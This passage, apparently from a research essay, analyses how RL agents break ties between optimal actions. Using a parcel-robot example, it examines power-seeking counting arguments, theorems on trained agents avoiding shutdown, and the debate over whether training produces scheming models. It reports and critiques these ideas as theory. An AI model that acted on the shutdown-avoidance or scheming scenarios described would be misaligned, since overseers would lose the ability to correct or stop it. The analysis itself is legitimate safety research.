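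*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) breaks ties differently. Its model fixes a numbered list of all possible probability distributions over outcomes and picks whichever tied distribution comes first. The robot chooses among four outcomes, each of which it can reach with certainty, and 18 of the 24 possible orders put a place on the right first. But once the list is fixed, the choice is not random, so a robot whose list starts with L always turns left, however many places there are on the right.

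The argument works only if the robot breaks ties using a second criterion that chooses among final places. Something must determine what the robot does at a tie, perhaps a learned goal or a by-product of the learning algorithm, and in a loose sense that is always a second criterion. But it may not choose among final places. A coin toss, for example, only chooses between the two turns.

A random choice among policies doesn't either. The robot has two possible turns at the fork and three possible exits from the hall, which makes six deterministic policies. Three of them turn left and differ only in what the robot would do in a hall it never enters. The other three turn right. Each side therefore has the same number of policies, even though the right leads to three end points and the left to only one.

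The criterion also has to distinguish between the places on the right. Suppose R1, R2 and R3 are identical offices, L is a storeroom, and the criterion depends only on the kind of room. If it is equally likely to favor offices or storerooms, the robot turns right half the time, and adding a fourth office would not change that. So before counting the tied outcomes, we need to know which differences between them affect the criterion.

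The assumption that the criterion favors each outcome equally often is harder to justify, because a majority of rankings, like a majority of reward functions, isn't a probability. The step from a majority to a probability is sound in one case, when we draw every state's score independently from the same distribution. Exchanging states then leaves the joint distribution of scores unchanged, and Turner and colleagues show that a statement about "most" distributions in the orbit becomes a statement about the one we started with. For the second criterion, this makes right at least as likely as left. If only the final places' scores matter and the distribution is continuous, the probability of right is exactly 3/4, because two places will almost never have the same score.

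This describes an observer who knows that some criterion is at work but has no information connecting it to one place more than another. A little information can overturn the result. If the robot has a habit of following the left-hand wall, or if the criterion favors places near a charger and the charger is at L, the robot will turn left even though there are three places on the right.

### The same argument as a lexicographic decision problem

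A lexicographic decision problem ranks its objectives and uses a lower-ranked one only to choose among options that tie on all the higher-ranked ones, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, add reward slack to this scheme and describe the lower-priority value functions as a way to break ties.

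If the training reward comes first and the second criterion comes next, the rule is

choice(s) = the action a in Slack(s, e) with the highest Q_second(s, a)

As before, Slack(s, e) contains the actions within e of the best, measured here by the training reward. Q_second(s, a) is the best score on the second criterion that the agent can get after action a if it chooses only actions in Slack at every later state. With e = 0, the second criterion only breaks exact ties, while a larger e lets it override small differences in the training reward.

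For the robot, both turns are in Slack(fork, 0), and all three exits are in Slack(hall, 0). Q_second is therefore L's score for turning left and the highest score among R1, R2 and R3 for turning right, with both discounted by the same amount. The reconstruction needs this comparison of one place with the best of three.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turn the rule into learning algorithms. One of them keeps a separate estimate of Q for each reward function and applies the rule to these estimates, with a small tolerance as the slack. The tolerance matters because estimates based on experience will rarely be exactly equal, even when the true values are.

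If several actions are still tied after the last reward, the algorithm picks one at random. With only the training reward, it would turn right at the fork half the time, because it chooses between the two turns and not among the places they lead to. A lexicographic learner tends toward the larger branch only if a further criterion ranks those places.

The convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires the tolerance to be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. At an exact tie the gap is zero, so no tolerance satisfies the condition as written. Presumably the condition concerns only actions with different values. They also say that one generally can't work out this upper limit on the tolerance in advance, and they prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require the tolerance to be below it. Under that guarantee, the eventual loss of the first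 reward is at most the earlier bound, e/(1 − γ), with the tolerance in place of e.

A lexicographic agent can choose differently from one that maximizes a weighted sum of its objectives. Suppose turning right reduces training reward by 0.01 and leads to a place that scores 1 on the second criterion, while L scores 0. Ignoring discounting, an agent that maximizes training reward plus w times the second score turns right whenever w is greater than 0.01. A lexicographic agent with no slack turns left however high the place on the right scores on the second criterion. If turning right doesn't reduce training reward, both agents turn right, even if w is only a millionth. At an exact tie, the strength of a preference doesn't affect the choice, so it can't be inferred from the choice.

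Priorities and slack can also change from one state to another. In Wray and colleagues' version of the self-driving car, when the driver is alert, travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack. When the driver is tired, roads on which the car can drive itself come first, with no slack. So an agent that never gives up reward in one state may be willing to give some up in another.

### Only outcomes within the slack count

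Suppose the robot now loses 0.5 of training reward if it goes from the hall to R2 or R3, but still loses nothing if it goes to R1 or L. Turning left and turning right are both still optimal, because the robot can turn right and continue to R1 without losing reward. But if the slack is less than 0.5, R2 and R3 are now outside it, and the second criterion applies only to L and R1. L outscores R1 in 12 of the 24 rankings, so the tendency to turn right disappears.

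Turning right still looks like keeping options open by other measures. The robot can reach three places from the hall and one from the corridor. Under independent uniform rewards, the POWER of the hall is still 3/4 and that of the corridor 1/2, because POWER does not depend on the training reward. The vote also still favors right. Two free places and two costly ones have the same pattern as the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, so right wins by 3 to 0 with three ties. But the robot's own reward function is one of those ties, where the second criterion gives no reason to favor right.

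In both versions of the building, the two turns at the fork are tied in training reward, so an observer who looked only at the fork could not tell the versions apart. The versions differ one step later, in the hall, where the robot has three penalty-free exits in one version and one in the other. Applying the argument therefore requires knowing the penalty for each outcome beyond the tied choice.

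The robot can even be more likely to choose the side with fewer reachable places. If we add a second free place, L2, at the end of the corridor and keep the charge for R2 and R3, the hall on the right still leads to three places and the corridor on the left to only two. But both places on the left are free, and only one on the right is. A second criterion that is equally likely to favor each of the three free places now sends the robot left with probability 2/3.

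With near-ties, the count also depends on whether the slack applies to each choice separately or to the total loss. Suppose turning right loses 0.01, going on from the hall to R3 loses another 0.01, and every other choice loses nothing. With a slack of 0.01 per choice, both steps are within the limit, so all three places on the right qualify, even though reaching R3 loses almost 0.02 in total. With a slack of 0.01 on the total loss, R3 no longer qualifies, and the probability of turning right falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

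Wray and colleagues apply the e/(1 − γ) bound in reverse, multiplying a total budget by (1 − γ) to get a limit for each choice. At γ = 0.99, a total budget of 0.01 becomes a limit of 0.0001 per choice. The right turn would then exceed the limit, so the robot would always go left. The conversion guards against an agent that uses the full limit at every step forever, and Wray and colleagues note that one can relax it in practice. It is much stricter than necessary for a robot that makes only two choices before it comes to rest.

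## Would a learned goal break ties toward more options?

Suppose the second criterion is a goal the robot learned in training. The training reward was zero everywhere past the fork, but the robot may still have come to prefer one final place to another. To estimate which way it will turn, we need to know which goals training could have produced and how likely each one is.

### Goals that fit the training data

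A trained agent's goal is not a random draw from all possible reward functions, because training shapes it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count a smaller collection than the earlier theorems did. They assume that the agent learns a goal and, for simplicity, treat this goal as a reward function of the agent's own, which may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behavior on the training data is optimal:

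G = { R : in every training state s, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under R }

A training state is one that the agent visited during training. All other states are new.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game where an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far end. The agent's behavior is optimal both under a reward for reaching the coin and under a reward for reaching the end of the level, so both rewards are in the set. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, their trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

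The training reward always belongs to the set, because the agent's behavior is optimal for it. The parcel robot's training reward gives all four final places a value of zero, so it fits the robot's behavior whichever way the robot turns.

### A swap that makes the agent avoid shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state from which it can't return to any training state. One of its actions shuts it down by moving it to a terminal state, where it collects the reward once. Its other actions lead to other new states, some of which are recurrent, meaning that the agent has a policy that is certain to keep returning it to them. No state has a negative reward.

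Suppose shutting down is optimal under some compatible goal. Swapping the rewards of the terminal state and a recurrent state puts the larger reward where the agent can collect it repeatedly and the smaller one where it can collect it only once. If the agent is patient enough for the repeated visits to outweigh a single one, shutting down is no longer optimal. The swap changes only the rewards of new states, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the altered goal fits the training data as well as the original.

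Suppose the robot is in an unfamiliar annex, one step away from a shutdown pad and three rooms, and can stay in any of the rooms. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward collected at every step from then on is worth ten times as much as the same reward collected once. If the pad has a reward of 20 and the rooms have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, shutting down is worth 20 and the best room is worth 10, so the robot shuts down. If we swap the pad's reward with that of any room, that room is worth 200 and the robot goes there instead.

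Each of these three swaps puts the 20 in a different room, so every goal that favors shutdown is matched with three that don't. If the swap works for n recurrent states, Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem gives at least n goals against shutdown for each goal in favor. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown under n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is three quarters in the annex.

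This share is a minimum. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the robot avoids shutdown in all 24 arrangements, because even when the 4 is on the pad, the room with the 3 is worth 30 and the pad only 4. The effect is partly due to the convention that a shut-down agent collects its reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent keeps collecting reward in the shutdown state, so the robot would choose the pad whenever the pad had the 4.

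The proof also has a small gap that matters for ties. Its key inequality fails when the terminal state and every state the agent can reach have zero reward. This happens when a robot in the annex cares only about parcels in its old building. All its available actions are equally good, and swapping one zero reward with another changes nothing. Strictly, the theorem has to exclude such goals, and whether this robot shuts down depends on how it breaks the tie.

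Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They also assume finitely many states and actions, rewards that are never negative, a high discount rate, and a new situation that is cut off from everything the agent saw in training. They ask for further work on relaxing these assumptions and finding out how likely they are to hold.

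### From new states to tied ones

The training reward ranks neither new states nor tied places. But the robot may have visited the tied places during training, and the compatible set depends on what it did there.

Here, the possible goals are the 24 rankings of the four final places, with all other rewards at zero. The table shows how many of these goals fit different training histories.

| What the robot did in training | Rankings that fit | Of these, right is best |
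|---|---|---|
| Every run ended before the fork | 24 | 18 |
| It always turned right, and runs ended in the hall | 18 | 18 |
| It always turned right and went on to R2 | 6 | 6 |
| It always turned left and went on to L | 6 | 0 |

In the first row, the fork is new to the robot. Krakovna and Kramar's argument applies, with L as the shutdown state and R1, R2 and R3 as the recurrent states. The robot doesn't need to be patient, since all four places are equally far away and it can stay in any of them. If each ranking is equally likely, the robot turns right with probability 3/4.

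In the other rows training has already settled the choice at the fork. A robot that always went to L can only have a goal that ranks L first, and a robot that always went to R2 can only have one that ranks R2 first. The number of places on each side no longer affects the result, because the set simply reproduces the behavior that we used to define it. (In the second row, the choice among the three exits from the hall is still open, and each exit is best under six of the remaining rankings.)

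The fork also shows that swapping the rewards of unvisited states can make a goal incompatible with training. A robot that always turned left could have gone to R1 instead. If we move a high enough reward to R1 from another unvisited place, turning left becomes a mistake, and the goal no longer fits training by the definition above. Krakovna and Kramar's claim that rearranging the rewards of new states always leaves a goal compatible with training is right for an annex that the robot could never have reached from its training states, but not for a reachable place like R1.

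So the 3-to-1 majority is a prediction about ties the agent hasn't met yet. A language model will meet many of these, since it rarely sees exactly the same conversation twice. But most of them will resemble earlier ties, and the theorem doesn't take that resemblance into account.

### A similar majority from random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a similar majority without permuting anything. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. For each way the world could turn out, he draws at random how much Sia wants it. The draws are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is therefore as likely to prefer one as the other.

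The odds change when one choice leads to further choices. In one of Gallow's examples, each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes, and how much Sia wants each one is drawn from the same distribution. If she commits to a plan on the first day, only one of her five plans takes the first prize. If she decides afresh each day, she compares the first prize with the best of the other four. Either way, she waits with probability 4/5. The fork likewise compares L with the best of three places on the right, so the same method gives the familiar 3/4 probability of going right.

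Gallow finds two other biases, toward acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, toward keeping one's present desires. He finds none toward survival or acquiring resources as such. He also cautions that the bias toward acts that allow more choices later may make such an act more likely than another without making it likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

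The bias also favors choices that could lead to more choices, even if they might lead to none. In a game Gallow describes, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps her alive, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she survives. Because so many plans begin with playing, Sia is much more likely to play, other things being equal.

The parcel robot shows the size of this effect. Suppose that turning right carries a 1 in 6 chance of falling down a stairwell and being wrecked, and that the strength of the robot's desire to be wrecked is drawn independently from the same normal distribution as its other desires. It still turns right about 72% of the time, compared with 75% without the stairwell. A robot that wanted to survive would be far more careful. It would therefore be a mistake to take the right turn as a sign of self-preservation, even if the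 robot had exactly the kind of long-range desires Gallow describes.

Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires would be random. He says it is fair to expect that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. His result can't support the premise of an even spread, because he starts by assuming a version of that premise.

### How evenly are goals spread over the tied places?

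We can replace the premise with something more general. Let w be the number of times more likely a goal that ranks L first is than a goal that ranks any particular place on the right first. With n places on the right,

probability of turning right = n/(n + w)

If the spread is even, w = 1 and the probability is Krakovna and Kramar's n/(n + 1). With three places on the right, the probability is one half at w = 3 and one quarter at w = 9. Most objections to the counting argument amount to saying that w is far from 1 or that it changes as n grows.

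The philosopher David Thorstad makes such an objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He describes an agent that values being shut down at 3, each of two states in one room at 2, and each of two states in a second room at 1. This agent shuts itself down. It would go to the second room if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, but it acts on the values it has, so facts about rearranged values, which Thorstad calls "motivationally inert", don't help us predict its behavior.

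Thorstad then considers whether the rearrangements might matter because they show that an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky to have its values. Perhaps a slightly different design or training environment could easily have produced one of the many rearrangements that resist shutdown. Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't plausible that a different upbringing could easily have reversed the two numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor a crime, but it hardly increases the chance that he would have become a criminal.

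The formula's w is enormous in this example, so a few more crimes on the other side make almost no difference. The best reply is that people get a great deal of feedback on robbery as they grow up, whereas the parcel robot's training gave L and R1 the same reward. Without such feedback, we have less reason to expect a strong lean toward one particular place. An even spread is therefore more defensible at a tie than in Thorstad's example, or in a case where an agent has learned why people might want to shut it down. Even so, the robot could have a strong lean that nobody has noticed.

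Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues against Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw. In his example, you come across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. You could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. If every goal that fits your past behavior were equally likely, your chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each additional option. But you will almost certainly walk away, because you have learned about theft in other situations. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn to represent general features such as theft, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He adds that "equally likely" needs to be defined when there are infinitely many reward functions, and suggests bounding and rounding the rewards so that only finitely many functions remain.

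This is a good objection to the uniform draw, which Krakovna and Kramar themselves present as a simplification. It also applies to ties. Suppose the robot trained in several buildings, and in some of them it earned a small reward for finishing its run near a charger. It might learn to prefer finishing near chargers, and then turn toward the side with a charger even in a building where the reward is zero everywhere past the fork.

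The snake example doesn't establish that the learned preference will be the one the developers had in mind. The CoinRun agent generalized smoothly to new levels, but it headed for the end of the level when the developers wanted it to go for the coin. Thorstad allows that current training may give systems too little experience of shutdown requests, and he thinks more would improve safety. So there are good reasons to doubt that w = 1, but we would need to know something about a particular model's training to say whether w is larger or smaller.

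### Enlarging one side until it wins the count

Even if w = 1 for the places as we have listed them, we could have listed them differently. Thorstad uses this freedom in his Dreamland problem, also in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He takes an environment in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, and replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

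Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways, each with a drawback. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could remove the danger just by telling our AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realize that all of Dreamland's states are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but defenders who give it must abandon the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

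The same trick works on the parcel robot. If we paint seven numbered squares on the floor of L and treat each as a separate final place at the same distance, there are seven places on the left and three on the right. Under an even spread, the probability of turning right falls from 3/4 to 3/10, though hardly anyone would expect the paint to change which way the robot turns.

The second response seems right, and counting can still be useful under it. If the goal gives all the squares the same score, they add nothing, like the three identical offices. But places can also be partly alike. Suppose the scores of all four places follow the same normal distribution, and L's score is independent of the others. If the three scores on the right are also independent of one another, the robot turns right 75% of the time. If each pair of them has a correlation of 0.5, it turns right about 67% of the time.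 At a correlation of 0.9, it does so about 58% of the time, not far above the 50% for identical offices.

Krakovna and Kramar come close to this point when they introduce goals. They first describe a goal as a set of internal representations of favored and disfavored outcomes, and refer to features of states. They then simplify this to a reward for each state, which lets every state have its own value. A goal made of features has to give the same value to states that share those features. If the robot cares only about chargers, it has to give the same score to all places without one.

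The argument may therefore work better for some ties than for others. If an agent can end up with money, information or a free afternoon, a wide range of goals would lead it to prefer one over another, because these outcomes differ in many ways. Far fewer goals would give it a preference among three similar offices.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Researchers have had much the same argument about whether to expect scheming. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the general pattern. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. Carlsmith reasoned this way in his report. He argued that many beyond-episode goals would lead a model to seek reward in training as a means to something else, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. In this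 sense, the models that training might produce include more schemers than non-schemers.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody. Networks that generalize have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that memorize their training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore many more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce memorizers. Their example is a network trained on 992 of 100 million four-digit addition problems. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also gets more than half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network learned to add.

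Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data, as shown by experiments from Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. By rewarding a network for failing on data outside its training set, Goldstein's group obtained networks with nearly perfect training accuracy and test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. These networks were often close, in their parameter values, to the ones that ordinary training finds. In the case that Belrose and Pope show, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on the test data. Ordinary training therefore avoids many bad solutions nearby, which a uniform draw would not do.

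They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we apply the rule to every angle at which a die could come to rest, instead of to its six faces, we should expect the die to land balanced on a corner quite often. The painted squares in L are a small example of the same problem.

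Defenders of counting answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has long argued that scheming is a serious risk, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said his own arguments were about the parameter settings that implement them, or about programs weighted by their simplicity. A simple function such as addition has many more parameter settings than a jumble of memorized answers, so this kind of count predicts that networks will generalize. Other commenters on the essay objected that the conclusion then depended entirely on the weighting. After seeing 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that a coin lands heads about 60% of the time, even though most possible guesses about its bias are wrong.

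Turner agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting arguments give practically no evidence that pretraining and light fine-tuning would produce a schemer, though he left aside systems that developers deliberately train as autonomous agents. He added that nobody understands the space of parameter settings well enough to carry out the count in Hubinger's version, and said that Hubinger accepts this. Carlsmith said that he relies more on a looser version of his argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training won't lead there. Belrose and Pope think that this version has the same fault.

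Both camps should agree that counting goals gives the probability that the parcel robot turns right only if training favors none of those goals. The addition network is strong evidence that training favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, but it isn't evidence about which way that preference would send the robot at a fork. A bias toward simple goals might send the robot to the nearest charger, or to the place that looks most like the end of its training runs, and either could be on the left or the right.

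One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that Langosco and colleagues corrected their CoinRun agent's behavior by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels. An astronomical number of strange goals would still have fit the new training data, yet the agent learned to go for the coin. If ties behave similarly, a small number of training runs in which R1 and L earned different rewards could outweigh any majority that comes from the number of places. Another commenter replied that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, so their good behavior doesn't show what a model would do if it understood its training and gave the right answers for reasons of its own. That reply has some force against using CoinRun to dismiss scheming, but it doesn't support the assumption that training draws goals uniformly.

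### Whether there is a goal to count

All these counts assume that the trained agent has a goal that it consults when it chooses. People often reach this assumption by treating trained policies as reward maximizers, which Turner has since warned against. Krakovna and Kramar cite his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* as a reason why an agent may not learn to pursue the training reward. In his view, reward is mainly a tool that controls how strongly each update changes the network. This alone gives us no reason to think that the trained policy represents reward or tries to get more of it. Turner, who has described himself as something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, regrets the thousands of hours he spent proving power-seeking theorems under the influence of the mistaken view that trained policies maximize reward.

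The warning weakens Krakovna and Kramar's argument less than it weakens a direct application of the original theorems to the training reward, because Krakovna and Kramar separate the learned goal from that reward at the outset. Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for the utility functions that a planning agent might represent internally. On this reading, we can apply them to a robot that pictures the four final places, scores each one and heads for the best.

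Belrose and Pope doubt that training usually produces such agents. They think a model learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that we talk about its goals to summarize those habits. They reject the picture of a general-purpose planner with a separate slot for its goal, partly because that much flexibility is hard to learn and has little use in training on a specific task. They also argue that a model can contain a search process with an explicit objective without pursuing that objective in its overall behavior. Their example is a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that, given enough proposals, the system would pick plans that merely fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than plans to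 blackmail the hospital's management.

How far this applies to a given model is an empirical question. A system trained to carry out long tasks may have to compare distant outcomes, and then the count over outcomes applies, with whatever weights training gave them. A robot that turns right out of habit never ranks the four places, so the count doesn't apply to it.

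## Which optimal policy does a learning algorithm settle on?

If the robot has no learned goal that ranks the final places, its learning algorithm breaks the tie. Algorithms differ in what they spread probability over, which changes the chance of a right turn even when the reward and building stay the same.

### What each rule spreads evenly

The simplest rule gives every tied action the same probability, so the robot turns right half the time. As before, choosing at random among the six deterministic policies also makes the probability of a right turn 1/2. If the rule instead makes every route through the building equally likely, that probability is 3/4, because three of the four routes start with a right turn.

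Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. A choice among n equally likely actions has entropy ln n, and a certain choice has entropy zero. Designers add the bonus to keep the agent trying different actions. To see what it does at the fork, let p be the probability of turning right. The turn itself has entropy

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

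The robot reaches the hall with probability p and can choose evenly among three exits there, which adds p ln 3. The corridor has only one way forward and adds nothing. The total is greatest when p/(1 − p) = 3, so the robot turns right with probability 3/4. At that point the total is 1.39, compared with 1.24 if the robot tosses a coin at the fork. (With discounting, the odds of turning right are 3^γ to 1, which is a probability of about 75% at γ = 0.99 and 63% at γ = 0.5.)

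The bonus depends on sequences of actions, even though its effect here looks like option preservation. Suppose the corridor has three doors that all open into L. The corridor then adds (1 − p) ln 3 to the bonus, the two sides balance, and the probability of turning right falls to 1/2. With nine doors it would be 1/4. In both cases, the robot can still reach one final place on the left and three on the right.

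| What the rule spreads evenly | Chance of right, one door to L | Chance of right, three doors to L |
|---|---|---|
| The two tied turns | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deterministic policies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Routes through the rooms | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Action sequences (greatest entropy) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Final places (greatest entropy) | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A light switch in L would have a much larger effect than extra doors. If the robot can flip the switch or leave it alone at every step, it collects entropy for as long as it stays there. At a discount rate of 0.99, this adds about 68 to the entropy of going left, while the three exits of the hall add about 1.1 to the entropy of going right. The robot would almost always turn left, toward the single final place with a switch.

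### When turning right costs a little

An algorithm with an entropy bonus maximizes reward plus t times entropy, where t sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the corridor has one door again and turning right loses c of reward. Ignoring discounting, the algorithm maximizes

−cp + t × [H(p) + p ln 3]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = 3 exp(−c/t)

The robot is therefore more likely to turn right than left when c is less than t ln 3. For t = 0.01, this limit is about 0.011. The toll of 0.01 from the earlier examples is just below it, and the robot turns right about 52% of the time. With the same toll, it turns right about 73% of the time at t = 0.1 and almost never at t = 0.001.

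At an exact tie, c is zero, so t drops out of the formula. The odds of the robot turning right are then 3 to 1 for any positive bonus, and the probability stays at 3/4 as the bonus is gradually lowered to zero.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a uniformly random policy only if every state has the same number of actions, though researchers often treat the two as equivalent. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the uniform policy's. It is zero only if the two policies agree. In a state with n actions, entropy equals ln n minus this divergence, and the ln n term varies between states if they have different numbers of actions.

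The original building has one action in the corridor and three in the hall. Taking the only door in the corridor matches the uniform policy exactly, and so does choosing evenly among the exits of the hall. The penalty is zero on both sides, so the robot turns right half the time.

### Learning without a bonus

An algorithm can favor some optimal policies over others even if nobody adds a bonus. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, studied a method in which a critic estimates how much reward each action leads to. The actor, which is the policy, keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. All scores start at zero, so the first policy picks every action equally often. Each round, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the critic's estimate to each score, so two actions that always have the same estimate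 keep equal scores and probabilities.

Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within a KL distance of ln k + 1/(1 − γ)² from the one that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in every state, where k is the number of actions. Their learner follows a single path through the environment, without restarts or forced exploration. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of the features that describe states and actions. They also assume that some optimal policy lets the agent get from any state to any other, which would hold for the parcel robot only if it went back for another parcel after each run.

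This is weaker than saying that the policy becomes uniform over optimal actions. With three actions and a discount rate of 0.9, the bound is about 101, which would allow a probability of turning right below 10^−80. The bound stops the probability from shrinking toward zero as training continues, but still allows values far from 1/2.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, identify the actual end point for a closely related method. Natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities, instead of how much it changes the parameters behind them. Müller and Cayci treat training as a continuous flow with exact gradients, in a finite environment where every policy along the way visits every state. They prove that the flow ends at the optimal policy closest to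 the starting one. "Closest" means the smallest KL divergence, added up over states and weighted by the discounted time the final policy spends in each. (They also describe Hu and colleagues' bound as growing with the number of updates, but k in that bound is the number of actions, so it stays fixed.)

If every action is tied, the flow never moves, and the robot keeps whatever odds it started with.

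The result changes when the robot can make mistakes after the fork. Suppose the corridor has three doors, only one door leads to L, and the robot loses reward if it opens either of the others. It still loses no reward by taking any of the hall's three exits. The two turns are tied for a robot that always opens the correct door. But if training starts from the uniform policy, the flow ends with odds of 3^γ to 1 for turning right, a probability of about 75% at γ = 0.99.

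The robot's lean toward turning right comes from early training. While it still opens wrong doors, turning left earns less, so the updates favor turning right. Once it has learned which door to use, the two turns earn the same and the updates stop, but the earlier shift remains.

The corridor's shortfall at any moment is the expected reward the robot still loses there by choosing wrong doors. The flow raises the logarithm of the good door's probability at a rate equal to this shortfall, and it raises the log-odds of turning right at γ times that rate. The good door's probability goes from 1/3 to 1, so its logarithm rises by ln 3 in total and the log-odds of turning right rise by γ ln 3. The amount of reward lost by choosing a wrong door doesn't affect these totals, because a smaller loss makes the rise slower but also makes it last longer.

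This shift doesn't average out over more runs, unlike the effect of a parcel dropped by chance on a left-hand run. The flow favors the side where an untrained robot is less likely to go wrong, regardless of how many final places the robot can reach there. If two of the three exits of the hall reduced the reward and all three doors in the corridor led safely to L, the robot would end up turning right only about 25% of the time, even though it could still reach three places on the right.

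Müller and Cayci also prove that after training for a time T, the flow's policy is exactly the one that maximizes reward minus 1/T times the KL distance from the starting policy. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a penalty for leaving the starting policy, with β = 1/T. With the toll of 0.01, a habit of turning right is almost unchanged after training for T = 10 and nearly gone after T = 1,000. The result proves Carlsmith's guess that longer training reduces slack, at least in this setting.

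### How the penalty is withdrawn

Developers sometimes use a bonus or penalty early in training and then withdraw it, because they ultimately care only about reward. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) show in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the way it is withdrawn can determine which optimal policy results. They study a KL penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy and call its strength the temperature.

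In a finite environment, lowering the temperature to zero leads to the optimal policy with the smallest visit-weighted KL divergence from the reference. Müller and Cayci's flow ends at the same policy when it starts from the reference.

Jhaveri and colleagues propose an alternative that calculates the value of each action at a low temperature σ, then chooses actions at a higher temperature τ. Both temperatures go to zero, but σ does so faster. In the limit, the agent follows the reference policy with the suboptimal actions removed, and the remaining actions in each state keep their relative probabilities.

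The two methods give different results for the robot with two wrong doors in its corridor. If the reference policy is uniform and γ = 0.99, the robot turns right about 75% of the time with the single temperature and 50% of the time with the pair of temperatures. If the reference policy turns right one time in ten, the figures are about 25% and 10%. The risk of a wrong door creates a value gap of γσ ln 3 between the two turns. Acting on that gap at temperature τ multiplies the odds of turning right by 3^(γσ/τ), which approaches 1 as σ/τ approaches 0.

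Jhaveri and colleagues demonstrate the difference in an environment with three states and two actions. In the first state, where two actions were tied, the learned policy settled on one of them when trained with a single temperature but kept choosing both equally often when trained with two.

In another of their experiments, two actions had the same average return, but one paid a fixed amount and the other paid double or nothing. They lowered the temperature to a billionth. With a single temperature, the calculation settled on different distributions of returns depending on whether the computer stored numbers in 32 or 64 bits. An algorithm that divides tiny value differences by a tiny temperature can turn rounding errors into a firm choice. The version with two temperatures was more stable, but precision still affected it somewhat.

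### When a reference model settles the tie

For a language model, the reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and it is far from uniform. The earlier formula for the odds implies that a penalty for leaving the reference preserves its odds at an exact tie. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows why:

−KL(π, π₀) = H(π) + sum over actions a of π(a) ln π₀(a)

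Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference. The first term on the right is an ordinary entropy bonus. The second is larger when the policy picks actions that are likely under the reference. Suppose the reference robot turns right one time in ten. The entropy term alone is greatest at an even split, and the second term alone is greatest if the robot always turns left. Their sum is greatest when the robot matches the reference and turns right one time in ten.

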